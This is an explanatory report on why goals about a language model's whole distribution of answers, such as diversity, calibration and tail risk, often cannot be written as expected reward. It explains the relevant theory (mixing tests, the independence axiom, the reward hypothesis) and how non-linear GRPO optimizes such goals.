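# Which alignment goals cannot be written as expected reward, and how to optimize them

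## Expected reward and goals about a whole distribution of answers

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text. The model answers a prompt, a program scores the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the average score. Much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, relies on this method.

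Scoring answers one at a time works for many goals, such as the correctness of a proof or the tact of a reply, but it fits some goals less well. A couple who ask a model for a baby name ten times probably want ten different names, and no single name shows whether they are getting that. Their goal is about how the model's answers vary over many tries. Whether an average of scores can express such a goal depends on the goal.

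### Policies and rewards

A language model builds an answer one piece of text at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece and draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the pieces drawn. Papers such as *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treat a model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. The probabilities of all possible answers to one prompt make up the output distribution.

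A reward is a score $r(x,y)$ for one answer $y$ to one prompt $x$. The expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is the average score, with each answer weighted by its probability:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

(With many prompts, one averages this over the prompts as well.)

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: two good names, A and B, and a string of gibberish, C. Their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so the expected reward is the probability of A plus the probability of B. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to A adds 0.01, whatever the policy's current probabilities are. This is because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, meaning it is the sum of each answer's probability times its fixed reward.

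A policy's expected reward is an average, so it cannot exceed the highest reward for any single answer. That maximum is 1 here, and a policy that always answers A reaches it. By the same argument, for any reward and any finite list of answers, no policy does better than always giving the highest-scoring answer.

Several policies can tie for the highest expected reward. If A and B each earn a reward of 1, then always answering A, always answering B, and every mixture of the two have an expected reward of 1. The couple with the baby would rank these policies quite differently. Changing the scores does not help them. If B earned 1.01 instead, always answering B would become the single best policy, even though hardly anyone could tell which name is better.

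### What mixing does to a goal

Mixing two policies means choosing between them with a coin toss, fair or biased, before each answer. The mixture's output distribution is the weighted average of the two policies' distributions. For example, if one policy always answers A and the other always answers B, mixing them with a fair coin gives A half the time and B half the time.

We can plot each mixture's score on a goal, with always A at the left end of the horizontal axis, always B at the right end and the even mixture in the middle. For expected reward, the graph is a straight line, which is flat in this example. For a goal that favors variety, the graph curves upward because the mixtures score higher than the ends. For other goals, it dips below the straight line between the ends.

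The arch is a concave goal and the chain a convex one. In symbols, a goal $F$ is concave if, for any two policies $p$ and $q$ and any weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$F(\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q)\;\ge\;\lambda F(p)+(1-\lambda)F(q),$$

and convex if the inequality runs the other way. A linear goal satisfies both, with equality.

Entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, is a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, and it is concave. Always answering A or always answering B gives entropy 0, while an even mixture of the two gives $\log 2$, about 0.69. Expected reward plus a positive multiple of entropy is still concave, and it favors spreading probability over A and B while keeping C rare. Entropy alone would be a poor goal for the couple because it is highest when A, B and C each come up a third of the time, even though C is gibberish.

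The average reward over the worst 5% of answers is an example of a convex goal. Always answering A scores 1 and always answering C scores 0. An even mixture of the two scores 0 rather than the halfway value of 0.5, because its worst 5% consists entirely of C's.

### How developers train language models

Rewards for language models mostly come from two methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the older method in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgments about which answers are better and fit a reward model, a second network that predicts those judgments as a number. Finally, they train the language model to score well with the reward model. The newer method uses a program to check the answer, so it needs no reward model. For example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20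 earns 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests.

A common training method for both routes is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then raises the probability of answers with positive results and lowers the probability of the rest, with a limit on the size of each update. Earlier methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained an extra network to predict the expected score, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

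Suppose a group has four answers, A, A, B and C, with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each A and B gets a push of +0.58 and C gets −1.73. If the group is instead A, A, B, B or A, A, A, A, every score equals the average and no answer gets a push. GRPO therefore treats a varied group of good answers the same as a repetitive one. (A group with no differences in score is wasted effort in any case, and Lambert reports that many developers keep only training problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.) More generally, Takakura and colleagues point out that GRPO and its relatives suit goals that are linear in the policy and don't apply directly to nonlinear ones.

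### The KL penalty

Few developers of preference-trained models maximize expected reward alone. A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, and a policy that chases its scores too far can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, most often the model as it stood before this stage of training. The result is the KL-regularized objective:

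$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows when the policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. It is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

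Unusually for this field, the best policy has an exact formula, and Lambert derives it in a few lines. Divide the objective by $\beta$ and flip its sign, so that the task is to minimize the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$. Define $Z(x)$ as the sum over all answers of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. The quantity to minimize then turns out to equal $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$, where

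$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the minimum is at $\pi=\pi^*$, where the divergence is zero. Each answer's probability under $\pi^*$ is its reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

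Suppose the reference model gives A half the time, and B and C a quarter each. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives A 59% of the time, B 30% and C 11%. With $\beta=0.1$, a much weaker penalty, A rises to 67% and B to 33%, while C drops to about 1 in 66,000. A stays twice as likely as B because their equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so changing $\beta$ can't add variety by making A and B more evenly likely.

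The KL penalty makes the objective non-linear. With $\beta=1$ and the same reference model, always answering A scores $1-\log 2$, or 0.31, and always answering B scores $1-\log 4$, or −0.39. An even mixture of A and B scores 0.65, whereas a linear objective would give it the average of the two scores, −0.04. The KL-regularized objective is concave, so anyone who trains with it is already optimizing something other than expected reward.

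Many implementations fold the penalty into the score, giving each answer $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This score is not a fixed reward, because it contains $\pi$ and so changes whenever the policy does.

The practice is also less common than it was. Lambert lists several reasoning models whose developers removed the penalty, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1. Their training runs were longer, and a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. For these models, the reward part of the objective is plain expected reward.

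### Tasks of many steps

In the standard setup for chat models, one prompt and one answer make up the whole episode. An agent that browses the web or works through a maze takes many actions, and each one affects the situation it faces next. Reinforcement learning calls the situation a state. The counterpart of the output distribution is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define it as the expected discounted number of visits:

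$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Expected total reward is $\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which has the same form as before, with visits in place of answer probabilities. When a single answer ends the task, the occupancy measure for a given prompt is the output distribution.

We work with visits because expected reward is generally not linear in the action probabilities when there are several steps. Suppose an agent turns left or right at a fork, then reaches another fork on whichever road it took and turns again. It earns 1 if both turns are the same, so always turning left earns 1, and so does always turning right. Tossing one coin at the start to choose between these two policies also earns 1, but tossing a fresh coin at each fork earns only 0.5 on average. This is because the single toss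 averages the two policies' occupancy measures, while the fresh tosses average their action probabilities. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and Hu, 2024) makes the corresponding point that, for other goals, a cost can be convex in the occupancy measure but not in the policy.

The geometry of the three-answer example also applies here. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that, with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. Its corners all come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so it is highest at some corner.

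Goals that are curved functions on this solid are studied under two names. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) minimizes a convex cost of the occupancy measure, and much related work is called "convex reinforcement learning". *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) maximizes a concave utility. The two problems are the same, because negating a convex cost gives a concave utility. The names can confuse newcomers, since "convex reinforcement learning" deals with goals that this report calls concave. Neither name covers maximizing a convex goal, such as the average of the worst 5%.

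The examples in this literature come mostly from robotics and games. An explorer should spread its visits widely, which again means high entropy, and an imitator should match an expert's pattern of visits. Zahavy and colleagues observe that every reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, while a maximum-entropy goal may have none. Lin and colleagues conclude that such goals cannot, in general, be written as an expected sum of fixed rewards.

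### Five families of goals

For language models, the goals that concern a whole distribution fall into five families.

- Diversity: when several answers are about equally good, the model should give each of them some of the time.
- Reflecting a population: on a question that divides people, the model's answers should divide in similar proportions.
- Calibration: of the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right.
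- The best of several attempts: when a user or a program draws many answers and keeps one, a policy should make at least one of them excellent, even at some cost to the typical answer.
- Tail risk: the worst outcomes should stay tolerable and serious harm should stay rare, however good the average is.

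## What it means for a reward to express a goal

Whether a reward can express one of these goals depends on which of two definitions of "express" researchers use. Some require the reward to rank every pair of policies as the goal does, while others require only that the reward and the goal have the same best policies.

Expected reward can have the same best policy as a goal but rank other policies differently. Suppose name B is only passable, so that A, B and C earn 1, 0.5 and 0, and suppose the goal is the average reward over the worst 5% of answers. Always answering A is the best policy for both this goal and expected reward. A policy that answers A 95% of the time and gibberish 5% of the time has a higher expected reward than always answering B, 0.95 against 0.5. But it does worse on the goal, because its worst 5% of answers average 0, while always answering B gives 0.5.

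If a reward ranks all policies correctly, the best policies under it are also the right ones, so matching the ranking is the stricter condition. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prefer this condition because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to distinguish better imperfect policies from worse ones. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) give the same reason in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*.

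Skalse and Abate also point out that matching the best policy can be trivially easy. Any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward that gives 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. But whoever writes this reward must already know what the policy does in every state, so training has little left to discover.

### The mixing test

We can quickly show that no fixed reward ranks policies as a given goal does by finding two policies that are equally good under the goal but whose mixture is better or worse.

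To see why, suppose that some reward, with expected reward $J$, ranks policies exactly as the goal $F$ does. Let $p$ and $q$ be two policies with $F(p)=F(q)$. Since the rankings agree, $J(p)=J(q)$. Expected reward is linear, so for any weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$J(\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q)=\lambda J(p)+(1-\lambda)J(q)=J(p).$$

The mixture ties with $p$ and $q$ under expected reward, so it has to tie with them under $F$ as well.

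Entropy fails this test because always choosing A and always choosing B both score 0, while an even mixture of the two scores $\log 2$. The proof doesn't depend on the particular scores, so choosing different ones can't help.

The worst-5% goal fails in the other direction, because mixing two policies with equal scores can lower the score. Always answering B scores 0.5, and so does answering A 97.5% of the time and C 2.5% of the time, because the worst 5% of those answers is half A and half C. An even mixture of these two policies answers C 1.25% of the time and B half the time. Its worst 5% is a quarter C and three quarters B, which averages 0.375.

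Whether a goal passes the test depends on how it ranks policies, not on its formula. The goal $e^{J}$, for instance, is nonlinear in the probabilities, but it passes because it ranks policies just as $J$ does. The reward itself can vary much less. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves, also by mixing policies, that two expected rewards rank all policies alike only if one equals the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for our three answers rank policies the same way as scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 keep the answers in the same order but change the ranking of policies. Always answering B now beats a policy that answers A 60% of the time and C 40%, whereas it lost under the earlier scores.

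Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a reward exists. Subramani and colleagues consider goals that require an outcome with at least a certain probability and give no credit for more. One such goal is to answer A at least half the time. It passes the test because any mixture of two policies that meet the goal also meets it, and any mixture of two that miss it also misses it. But always answering A ties with an even mixture of A and B, and a reward can reproduce that tie only if A and B have the same score. Always answering B would then tie with them too, even though it misses the goal.

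Skalse and Abate prove similar impossibility results for most goals that combine several rewards and for aversion to risk.

### When the best policy is a mixture

For some goals, no reward makes the right policy optimal, even if the designer doesn't need it to rank every policy correctly.

Suppose that a goal has exactly one best policy, $\pi^*$, and that this policy gives several different answers some of the time. Let $r$ be any fixed reward that makes $\pi^*$ optimal, and let $M$ be the highest score that $r$ gives to any answer. Always giving the highest-scoring answer earns $M$, so an optimal policy must earn $M$ too:

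$$\sum_y \pi^*(y)\,\big(M-r(y)\big)=0.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero, and every answer that $\pi^*$ gives must score exactly $M$. Any other policy that gives only these answers, in any proportions, therefore also earns $M$.

A reward that makes an even mixture of A and B optimal also makes a 99-to-1 mixture and always answering A optimal. The policy a user gets depends on the starting model and on randomness in training. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no reward can make the only optimal policy.

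They also work out exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal ones when a task has several steps. A set qualifies if and only if we can list acceptable actions for each state so that the set contains every policy that keeps to the lists and no others. "Always go in the same direction" fails this condition. If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then left and right are both acceptable in every state, so a zigzag is optimal too.

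Zahavy and colleagues proved a matching lemma for concave goals, which Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) restate in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*. According to the lemma, there is a task and a concave goal for which no reward on states and actions has the same set of optimal occupancy measures as the goal. This follows because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, and some entropy goals do not. The lemma shows only that such a case exists. Many concave goals, such as imitating a deterministic expert, do have a deterministic optimal policy, and the trivial reward above works for those.

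Çelikok and colleagues describe a consequence for people who infer rewards from behavior. They imagine a ship's captain who values three ports at 10, 5 and 1 and shark-infested water at −100. Because the captain is tired and prone to steering errors, he or she avoids the direct route to the best port and takes a wide path, with room for error, to the second-best one. The tired captain's problem has a concave goal. Standard methods assume that the captain maximizes expected reward, and only the direct route does that under the true reward. An observer using these methods would therefore rule out the true reward, however many voyages they watched.

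### The independence axiom

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied a version of this problem with gambles in place of policies. They asked when a person's preferences among gambles amount to maximizing the average of some number assigned to each prize. This happens exactly when the preferences satisfy four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains these axioms using pieces of fruit as examples.

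Completeness requires that, for every pair of gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, so someone who likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, must like the apple at least as much as the chocolate. Continuity requires that if the banana ranks between the other two, some weighted coin flip between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

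A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. Then two thirds prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle with these proportions to show that giving each answer a single score cannot fit all three comparisons.

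The remaining axiom is independence. Imagine two coins with the same weighting. Heads wins an apple on one coin and a banana on the other, and tails wins chocolate on both. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the coin with the apple, whatever the weighting. In symbols, for any gambles $p$, $q$ and $s$ and any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$p\succsim q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \lambda p+(1-\lambda)s\;\succsim\;\lambda q+(1-\lambda)s,$$

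where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as".

A policy answering one prompt is a gamble whose prizes are answers, so the theorem applies directly. The mixing test is the special case of independence in which $p$ and $q$ are equally good and $s$ is $q$. The right-hand gamble is then $q$, so the mixture on the left must tie with $q$. Independence also rules out the threshold goal, which passes the mixing test. Under that goal, always answering A ties with an even mixture of A and B. But after each is mixed half and half with always answering B, the first policy gives A half the time and the second only a quarter, so they no longer tie.

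If a goal assigns each policy a number that changes smoothly with the probabilities, it satisfies the other three axioms. Entropy and the average of the worst 5% are examples. Whether a fixed reward can match the ranking given by such a goal depends only on whether the goal satisfies independence.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. This claim is known as the reward hypothesis, and Bowling and colleagues set out the conditions under which it holds.

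They take a goal to be a preference among distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onward, its histories always are. (Two policies that produce the same histories therefore tie, even if they would behave differently in a situation that never arises.)

If such preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the reward at each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But computing this reward may require a perfect memory of the whole history. Most reinforcement learning uses rewards that depend only on the latest step, and for these Bowling and colleagues need a further axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

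Let $t$ be a single step, and write $t\cdot A$ for a future $A$ with that step put in front of it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big),$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. An extra step at the start may shrink the difference between two futures, by a factor that depends only on the step, but it can't reverse it. (The official version uses coin tosses in place of utilities, so that it refers only to preferences.) When $\gamma(t)=1$, the axiom has a simple reading. Given two futures with equal chances, the agent doesn't mind which of them the extra step would delay.

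The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward $r(t)$, a discount $\gamma(t)$ and a function $u$ such that $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$ and the average of $u$ ranks the distributions correctly. The discount can vary from step to step, unlike the constant one in most textbooks. Bowling and colleagues have also published a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

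The extra axiom fails for the couple choosing a baby name. If the model has just suggested A, they want B next, and if it has just suggested B, they want A. The earlier step reverses their preference, which no value of $\gamma(t)$ allows. They can still satisfy independence, because they may well value a lottery between two pairs of names at the average of the pairs' values. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent should take different actions in two states, and mention that the usual repair is to redefine the state so that it records the earlier action.

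So the hypothesis holds for some goals and fails for others. How much to worry about the failures is a matter of taste. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, ask designers to notice what they give up by writing down a reward. Completeness, for example, rules out the view, familiar in ethics, that happiness and justice may not be comparable. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that comparing policies by what their histories eventually look like is only one of several choices.

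### Is a wish for variety irrational?

The independence axiom is regarded as a rule of rational choice, but a preference for entropy violates it. Either wanting varied answers is irrational, or the axiom has been misapplied.

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Within each pair, the two options share an 89% chance of the same prize, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Without that shared part, the pairs are identical, so independence requires the same choice in both. A common defense of these people is that the prizes are badly described, because winning nothing after turning down a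 certain $1 million is worse than merely winning nothing.

I think much the same defense works for variety.

If the couple ask for a name only once, they have no reason to care whether the model tossed a coin first, since they read one name either way. If they ask ten times, they receive a list of ten names, and they prefer lists without repeats. A coin toss between two lists is worth the average of the two, as independence requires. Their preference for variety violates independence only if we describe the outcome as a single answer.

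With more users, the outcome includes more answers. Suppose a million couples each ask once for a baby name. None of them can complain about getting A, but people may well mind a generation of children with the same name, and that objection concerns all million answers together. With so many draws, each name's share will be very close to its probability under the policy, so scoring the whole collection amounts to scoring the output distribution.

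Rock, paper, scissors is a harder case for the independence axiom, because the opponent may study the policy. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Against an opponent who knows the policy and plays the best reply, always playing rock or always playing paper scores −1. An even mixture of the two scores −0.5, and playing all three equally often scores 0, so it is reasonable to want to be unpredictable. Independence fails because changing the policy changes the opponent's behavior, so the policy is not a gamble with fixed prizes.

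Redescribing outcomes can stop the axiom from ruling anything out. If the description of an outcome may include the policy that produced it, then $F(\pi)$ itself can serve as the reward, and every numerical goal becomes an expected reward. Subramani and colleagues note that, with finitely many possible histories, any ranking that cannot be produced by scoring whole histories must violate continuity or independence, and they wonder how much anyone gains from such goals. Their doubt seems fair when a history contains everything that people care about, but it has less force for a language model whose training program processes one answer at a time.

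### Scoring something larger than one answer

A reward can express even the goals covered by the impossibility proofs if it scores a large enough object. Developers can often use such a reward, though its drawbacks depend on which object it scores.

In the first case, the reward scores a set of answers. For example, it can be 1 if two independently drawn answers are different good names, and 0 otherwise. If A and B are both good names and the policy answers A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the expected reward is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0 for always answering A, about 0.02 for a 99-to-1 mixture and 0.5 for an even one, so the even mixture is the only best policy for this fixed reward on pairs. The earlier proofs don't apply because the expected reward is linear in the probabilities of pairs but quadratic in the probabilities of single answers.

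One cost is that a single payment covers two answers, and the training method has to work out how much credit each deserves. Another is that a thousand possible names make a million ordered pairs, which is a lot to judge if the scores come from people. The designer also has to decide what counts as variety. Suppose there are three good names. A policy that splits evenly between two of them produces a differing pair 50% of the time, and one that gives them 68%, 16% and 16% of the time does so 49% of the time. By entropy, the order is reversed, at 0.69 against 0.85. (A different way out keeps the single answers and recomputes their scores as the policy changes.)

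A reward can also depend on the agent's whole history. Subramani and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses among three actions. A reward machine, a small program that tracks which actions the agent has taken, gives a single reward of 1 when the agent has taken all three. A discount of 0.99 per step makes the reward worth more the sooner it arrives. An agent that chooses evenly at random needs 5.5 steps on average to earn it, while one that chooses with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% needs 150. Without the discount, the two would earn the same.

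The machine needs enough memory to distinguish every combination of actions taken so far, which means eight combinations for three actions and 1,024 for ten. If the agent can also see the history, it doesn't need randomness, because it can take the three actions in turn. A chat model that starts each conversation afresh can't do this.

In the last example, a model answers a question and states a probability $c$ that its answer is right. The reward is $1-(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $1-c^2$ if it is wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time gets an average reward of 0.84 by stating 80%, and 0.80 by stating 100%. This reward is a proper scoring rule, which means its average is highest when the stated probability is the true one. The reward function is fixed and scores each answer separately.

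The model has to state its confidence as a number, which changes what users see. For a given accuracy, the reward is highest when the stated confidence is honest, but a higher reward does not always mean better calibration. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and earns 0.75. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 80% is off by ten points but earns 0.90. Most users would probably prefer the second model, but anyone who wanted to measure calibration alone would need a different metric.

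### Goals about what an agent could do

Some goals depend on possibilities that don't appear in any history, however long. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their example is the instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting point. The agent need never go back, so we can't tell from its actions alone whether it obeyed. They prove that an ordinary reward can rank policies as such a task does in any one environment, but that no single reward can do so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. To write the reward for one environment, a designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return, and people often use reinforcement learning because they lack that information. Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm that learns how easily the agent could return from each state and uses that estimate in the reward, but they leave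 building and testing it to future work.

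## Training on a reward that is recomputed as the policy changes

No fixed score for single answers can make an even mixture of A and B the only best policy, but a score that changes during training can lead a policy to that mixture. At each step, the training program computes which answers would most advance the goal if the current policy gave them slightly more often. It rewards those answers for one small update, then recomputes the rewards.

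This works because a smooth goal is almost linear near any one policy, even if it is curved overall. A linear goal is an expected reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning can increase.

### The first variation

The reward for the next update is the goal's first variation, the rate at which the goal changes when we move a little probability to a given answer. To define it, take the current policy $\pi$ and mix in a small share $\varepsilon$ of another policy $q$. The first variation of a goal $F$ at $\pi$ is the function $g_\pi(y)$ for which, whatever $q$ is,

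$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}F\big(\pi+\varepsilon(q-\pi)\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\sum_y g_\pi(y)\,\big(q(y)-\pi(y)\big).$$

Adding the same constant to every $g_\pi(y)$ makes no difference, because the changes in probability sum to zero. (GRPO subtracts the group's average score anyway.)

The first variation of expected reward is $r(y)$ for every policy. For entropy, the derivative of $-\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $-\log\pi(y)-1$, and dropping the constant leaves $-\log\pi(y)$. An answer the policy gives 80% of the time therefore gets a reward of 0.22, and one it gives 10% of the time gets 2.30.

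Suppose the goal in the earlier example, with two good names (A and B, reward 1 each) and gibberish (C, reward 0), is expected reward plus 0.5 times entropy. The recomputed reward is $r(y)-0.5\log\pi(y)$. For a policy that answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, this gives 1.11 for A, 2.15 for B and 1.15 for C.

These rewards are reliable only near the policy for which we computed them. The predicted gain from moving one percentage point of probability from A to B is 0.0104, close to the true gain of 0.0101. The predicted gain from moving 70 points is 0.73, but that move only swaps the shares of A and B, so the true gain is zero.

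A convenient small step is to multiply each answer's probability by $\exp(\eta\,g_\pi(y))$ and rescale the results to sum to 1. The step size $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves. With $\eta=1$, the example goes like this:

| Updates | Probabilities of A, B, C | Recomputed rewards of A, B, C | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.11, 2.15, 1.15 | 1.220 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20, 1.72, 1.22 | 1.323 |
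| 2 | 0.58, 0.34, 0.08 | 1.27, 1.53, 1.28 | 1.364 |
| 3 | 0.52, 0.40, 0.07 | 1.32, 1.45, 1.33 | 1.375 |
| 6 | 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | 1.37, 1.39, 1.37 | 1.379 |
| Optimum | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 1.38, 1.38, 1.38 | 1.379 |

We can check the last row with the formula for the KL-regularized objective. Entropy equals $\log 3$ minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy, so this goal is a KL-regularized objective with a uniform reference model and $\beta=0.5$. Its best policy chooses A, B and C in the proportions $e^2:e^2:1$.

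In the first row, the gibberish gets a slightly higher reward than the good name A because it is much rarer. But its reward is below the policy's average of 1.22, so its probability still falls.

At the optimum, all three answers earn the same recomputed reward, so training no longer changes the policy. If we froze the rewards there, every policy would earn the same reward, including one that always answers with gibberish. If we instead froze the rewards in the first row and kept training, the policy would end up always answering B, which scores 1 on the goal, worse than the starting policy.

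Other goals have other first variations, and many of them give gibberish nothing for being rare. Suppose that one audience likes only A and another likes only B, and that the goal is a smoothed minimum of the two audiences' average satisfaction, one of the ways of combining rewards that Takakura and colleagues list:

$$F(\pi)=-\tfrac15\log\!\Big(\tfrac12e^{-5\pi(A)}+\tfrac12e^{-5\pi(B)}\Big).$$

At the same starting policy, A earns 0.03, B earns 0.97 and C earns 0. Almost all the reward goes to B, the answer the worse-served audience likes, but it shifts back toward A as B becomes more common.

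### Non-linear GRPO

Takakura and colleagues turned this idea into a training method for language models, which they call non-linear GRPO. They built it for models whose users draw several answers and keep the best, but it applies to any goal with a first variation. One update has three steps:

1. Draw a group of answers to a prompt from the current model. (They use eight.)
2. Estimate the first variation from the group, which gives one number for each answer.
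3. Make an ordinary GRPO update, with these numbers as the scores and with a KL penalty.

Only the second step differs from ordinary GRPO, so developers can keep the rest of their code.

The theory concerns an idealized version. Let the full goal be $V(\pi)=R(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $R$ may be nonlinear. In round $t$, the next policy is the one that maximizes

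$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,g_{\pi_t}(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),$$

where $g_{\pi_t}$ is the first variation of $R$ at the current policy. The last term keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the linear approximation is good. Without the penalty for leaving the reference model, the solution is the multiplicative step from the example.

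The convergence proof needs two assumptions about $R$. The first is that $R$ is concave, which means that the linear approximation never underestimates it. The second limits the overestimate. For some number $L$ and any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$R(\pi')\;\ge\;R(\pi)+\sum_y g_\pi(y)\big(\pi'(y)-\pi(y)\big)-L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi).$$

For entropy, the overestimate is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)$, so $L=1$, and for half the entropy $L=0.5$. The theorem sets the step size to $1/L$, which is 2 in our example. A single update then reaches the optimum exactly, because the approximation minus its penalty equals the goal itself, which is true of few goals.

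Under these assumptions, and with $\beta>0$, the shortfall after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_T)\;\le\;\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)}{(1+\beta/L)^T-1}.$$

The core of the proof is an inequality for a single round:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{t+1})\;\le\;L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)-(L+\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}).$$

The left side cannot be negative, since $\pi^*$ is the best policy, so the divergence between $\pi^*$ and the current policy is multiplied by at most $L/(L+\beta)$ in each round. With $L=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence shrinks by at least 9% per round. If it starts at 1, the bound on the shortfall is 0.06 after 10 rounds and 0.0009 after 50.

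With a weak KL penalty, this geometric convergence appears only after many rounds. Until $T$ reaches roughly $L/\beta$, the bound is close to $L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)/T$, so halving it takes twice as many rounds. In one of their experiments, Takakura and colleagues use a $\beta$ of 0.0001 and train for 3,000 steps. Even with $L=1$, the bound would start to shrink geometrically only after about 10,000 steps.

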